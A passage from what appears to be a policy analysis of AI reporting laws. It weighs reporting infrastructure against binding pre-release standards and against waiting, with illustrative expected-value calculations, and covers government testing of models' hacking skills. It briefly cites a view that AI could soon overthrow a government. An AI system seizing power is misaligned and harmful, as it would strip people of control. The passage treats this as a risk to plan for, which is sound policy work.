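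Londono's concern is more convincing when something other than the information drives the new rules. An office with staff and a budget has a reason to look for more work, and a legislature can add a duty to an existing form more easily than it can create a new agency. Lawmakers could require a new vote before any reporting office gains the power to approve models, but they can't stop a later legislature from holding that vote. Someone who would oppose controls regardless of the evidence therefore has good reason to oppose the reports too.

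### Dangerous knowledge and leverage

Some of the information is itself dangerous. A government that tests a model's hacking skills learns which systems the model can break into. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency, which also breaks into foreign networks, chooses the models for testing. If a test reveals a flaw in widely used software, the agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own use. Reports about training methods also give foreign spies another place to look for those methods. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher.

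Companies also fear what officials might do with this knowledge. A president who dislikes a company could use its incident reports to justify investigating it or cancelling a government contract. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. This would explain why the draft makes it so hard for the government to block a model.

This objection applies more to detailed tests of a model's hacking skills, which may reveal a lot that could help an attacker, than to incident notices, which reveal little. A law could keep model weights and training recipes out of the files, log every official who opens a file, and require testers to tell software makers about flaws within a fixed time. It could also bar officials from using the reports in procurement or unrelated investigations, though a determined president might ignore such limits.

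Leaving the government uninformed is also dangerous. Even without a reporting law, the administration has already made Anthropic suspend access to a model, so a lack of reports didn't protect the company. If Christiano is right about how soon AI could overthrow a government, officials who can't see inside the laboratories would also be relying on a few companies to behave well. The sooner that could happen, the more valuable the information is, both to a government defending itself and to one that wants to misuse the technology.

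### Information that nobody acts on

If officials never act, the infrastructure has a cost and no benefit, however good the reports are. California's emergency office can't order a developer to do anything, even after an alarming report, and American derivatives regulators could do little with their swap records in 2013.

The formula treats officials' willingness to act as fixed, but it can change quickly, including in response to new information. After a serious AI incident, a government that had ignored its reports for years might want answers within a day. By then it would be too late to hire testers or recover old logs, so the infrastructure can be worth building even if officials ignore it most of the time. Legislators can also make action more likely in advance by giving an office legal powers and a trigger for using them. In the four-year case, the system would still cover its cost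 if officials acted on one in 16 important findings, though no law can guarantee even that rate.

### Binding standards now, or waiting

Legislators have limited time and goodwill, so they also need to compare the infrastructure with other bills they could pass. Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, wants the government to test frontier models before release and block any that fail. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that voluntary review won't last, that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small, and that any compulsory system needs a properly funded CAISI, whether CAISI or licensed private assessors run the tests. Much of the first year's spending would therefore be the same whether legislators chose the infrastructure or Third Way's policy.

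The same illustrative model can compare the two for arrival in four years. Binding standards have more effect once they apply, because companies must comply without waiting for an official to react to a report, so the chance of action rises to 80%. But legislators have to write them before they know much about the risks, so they fit the technology only 50% of the time. They are also harder to finish, with a 70% chance of working by arrival, and delays and product changes raise the total cost to $1 billion:

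0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 10,000 − 1,000 = $1,800 million

If both laws were certain to pass, standards would be worth $1,800 million and reporting $1,500 million. If Congress has a 60% chance of passing a reporting law and a 30% chance of passing standards, reporting is worth $900 million and standards $540 million. Pursuing standards would be better only if they were at least 83% as likely to pass as reporting. An event like the Hugging Face breach could make them that likely, though only for a few months. Legislators who already had a draft of the standards could act in that time. A law that combined reporting with a narrow emergency power would lose less if the opportunity never came.

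If arrival is a year away, a full set of standards would also come too late. Congress could instead pass a short emergency law that lets officials halt a model. It could pass the interim reporting measures at the same time, because the power to halt a model would do little good if officials didn't know when to use it.

Waiting is best if arrival is 15 years away and the government gets enough warning. Suppose it spends nothing for 12 years and then learns that arrival is three years off. With an 80% chance of finishing in time and an 80% chance that the new system fits, the result is:

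0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 10,000 − 300 = $1,620 million

This is about ten times the value of running a system for all 15 years. But it requires the government to get at least two years' warning, and a government that had put off monitoring would have less information to spot the signs.

The forecasters have recently had much less warning than that. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by at least that much.
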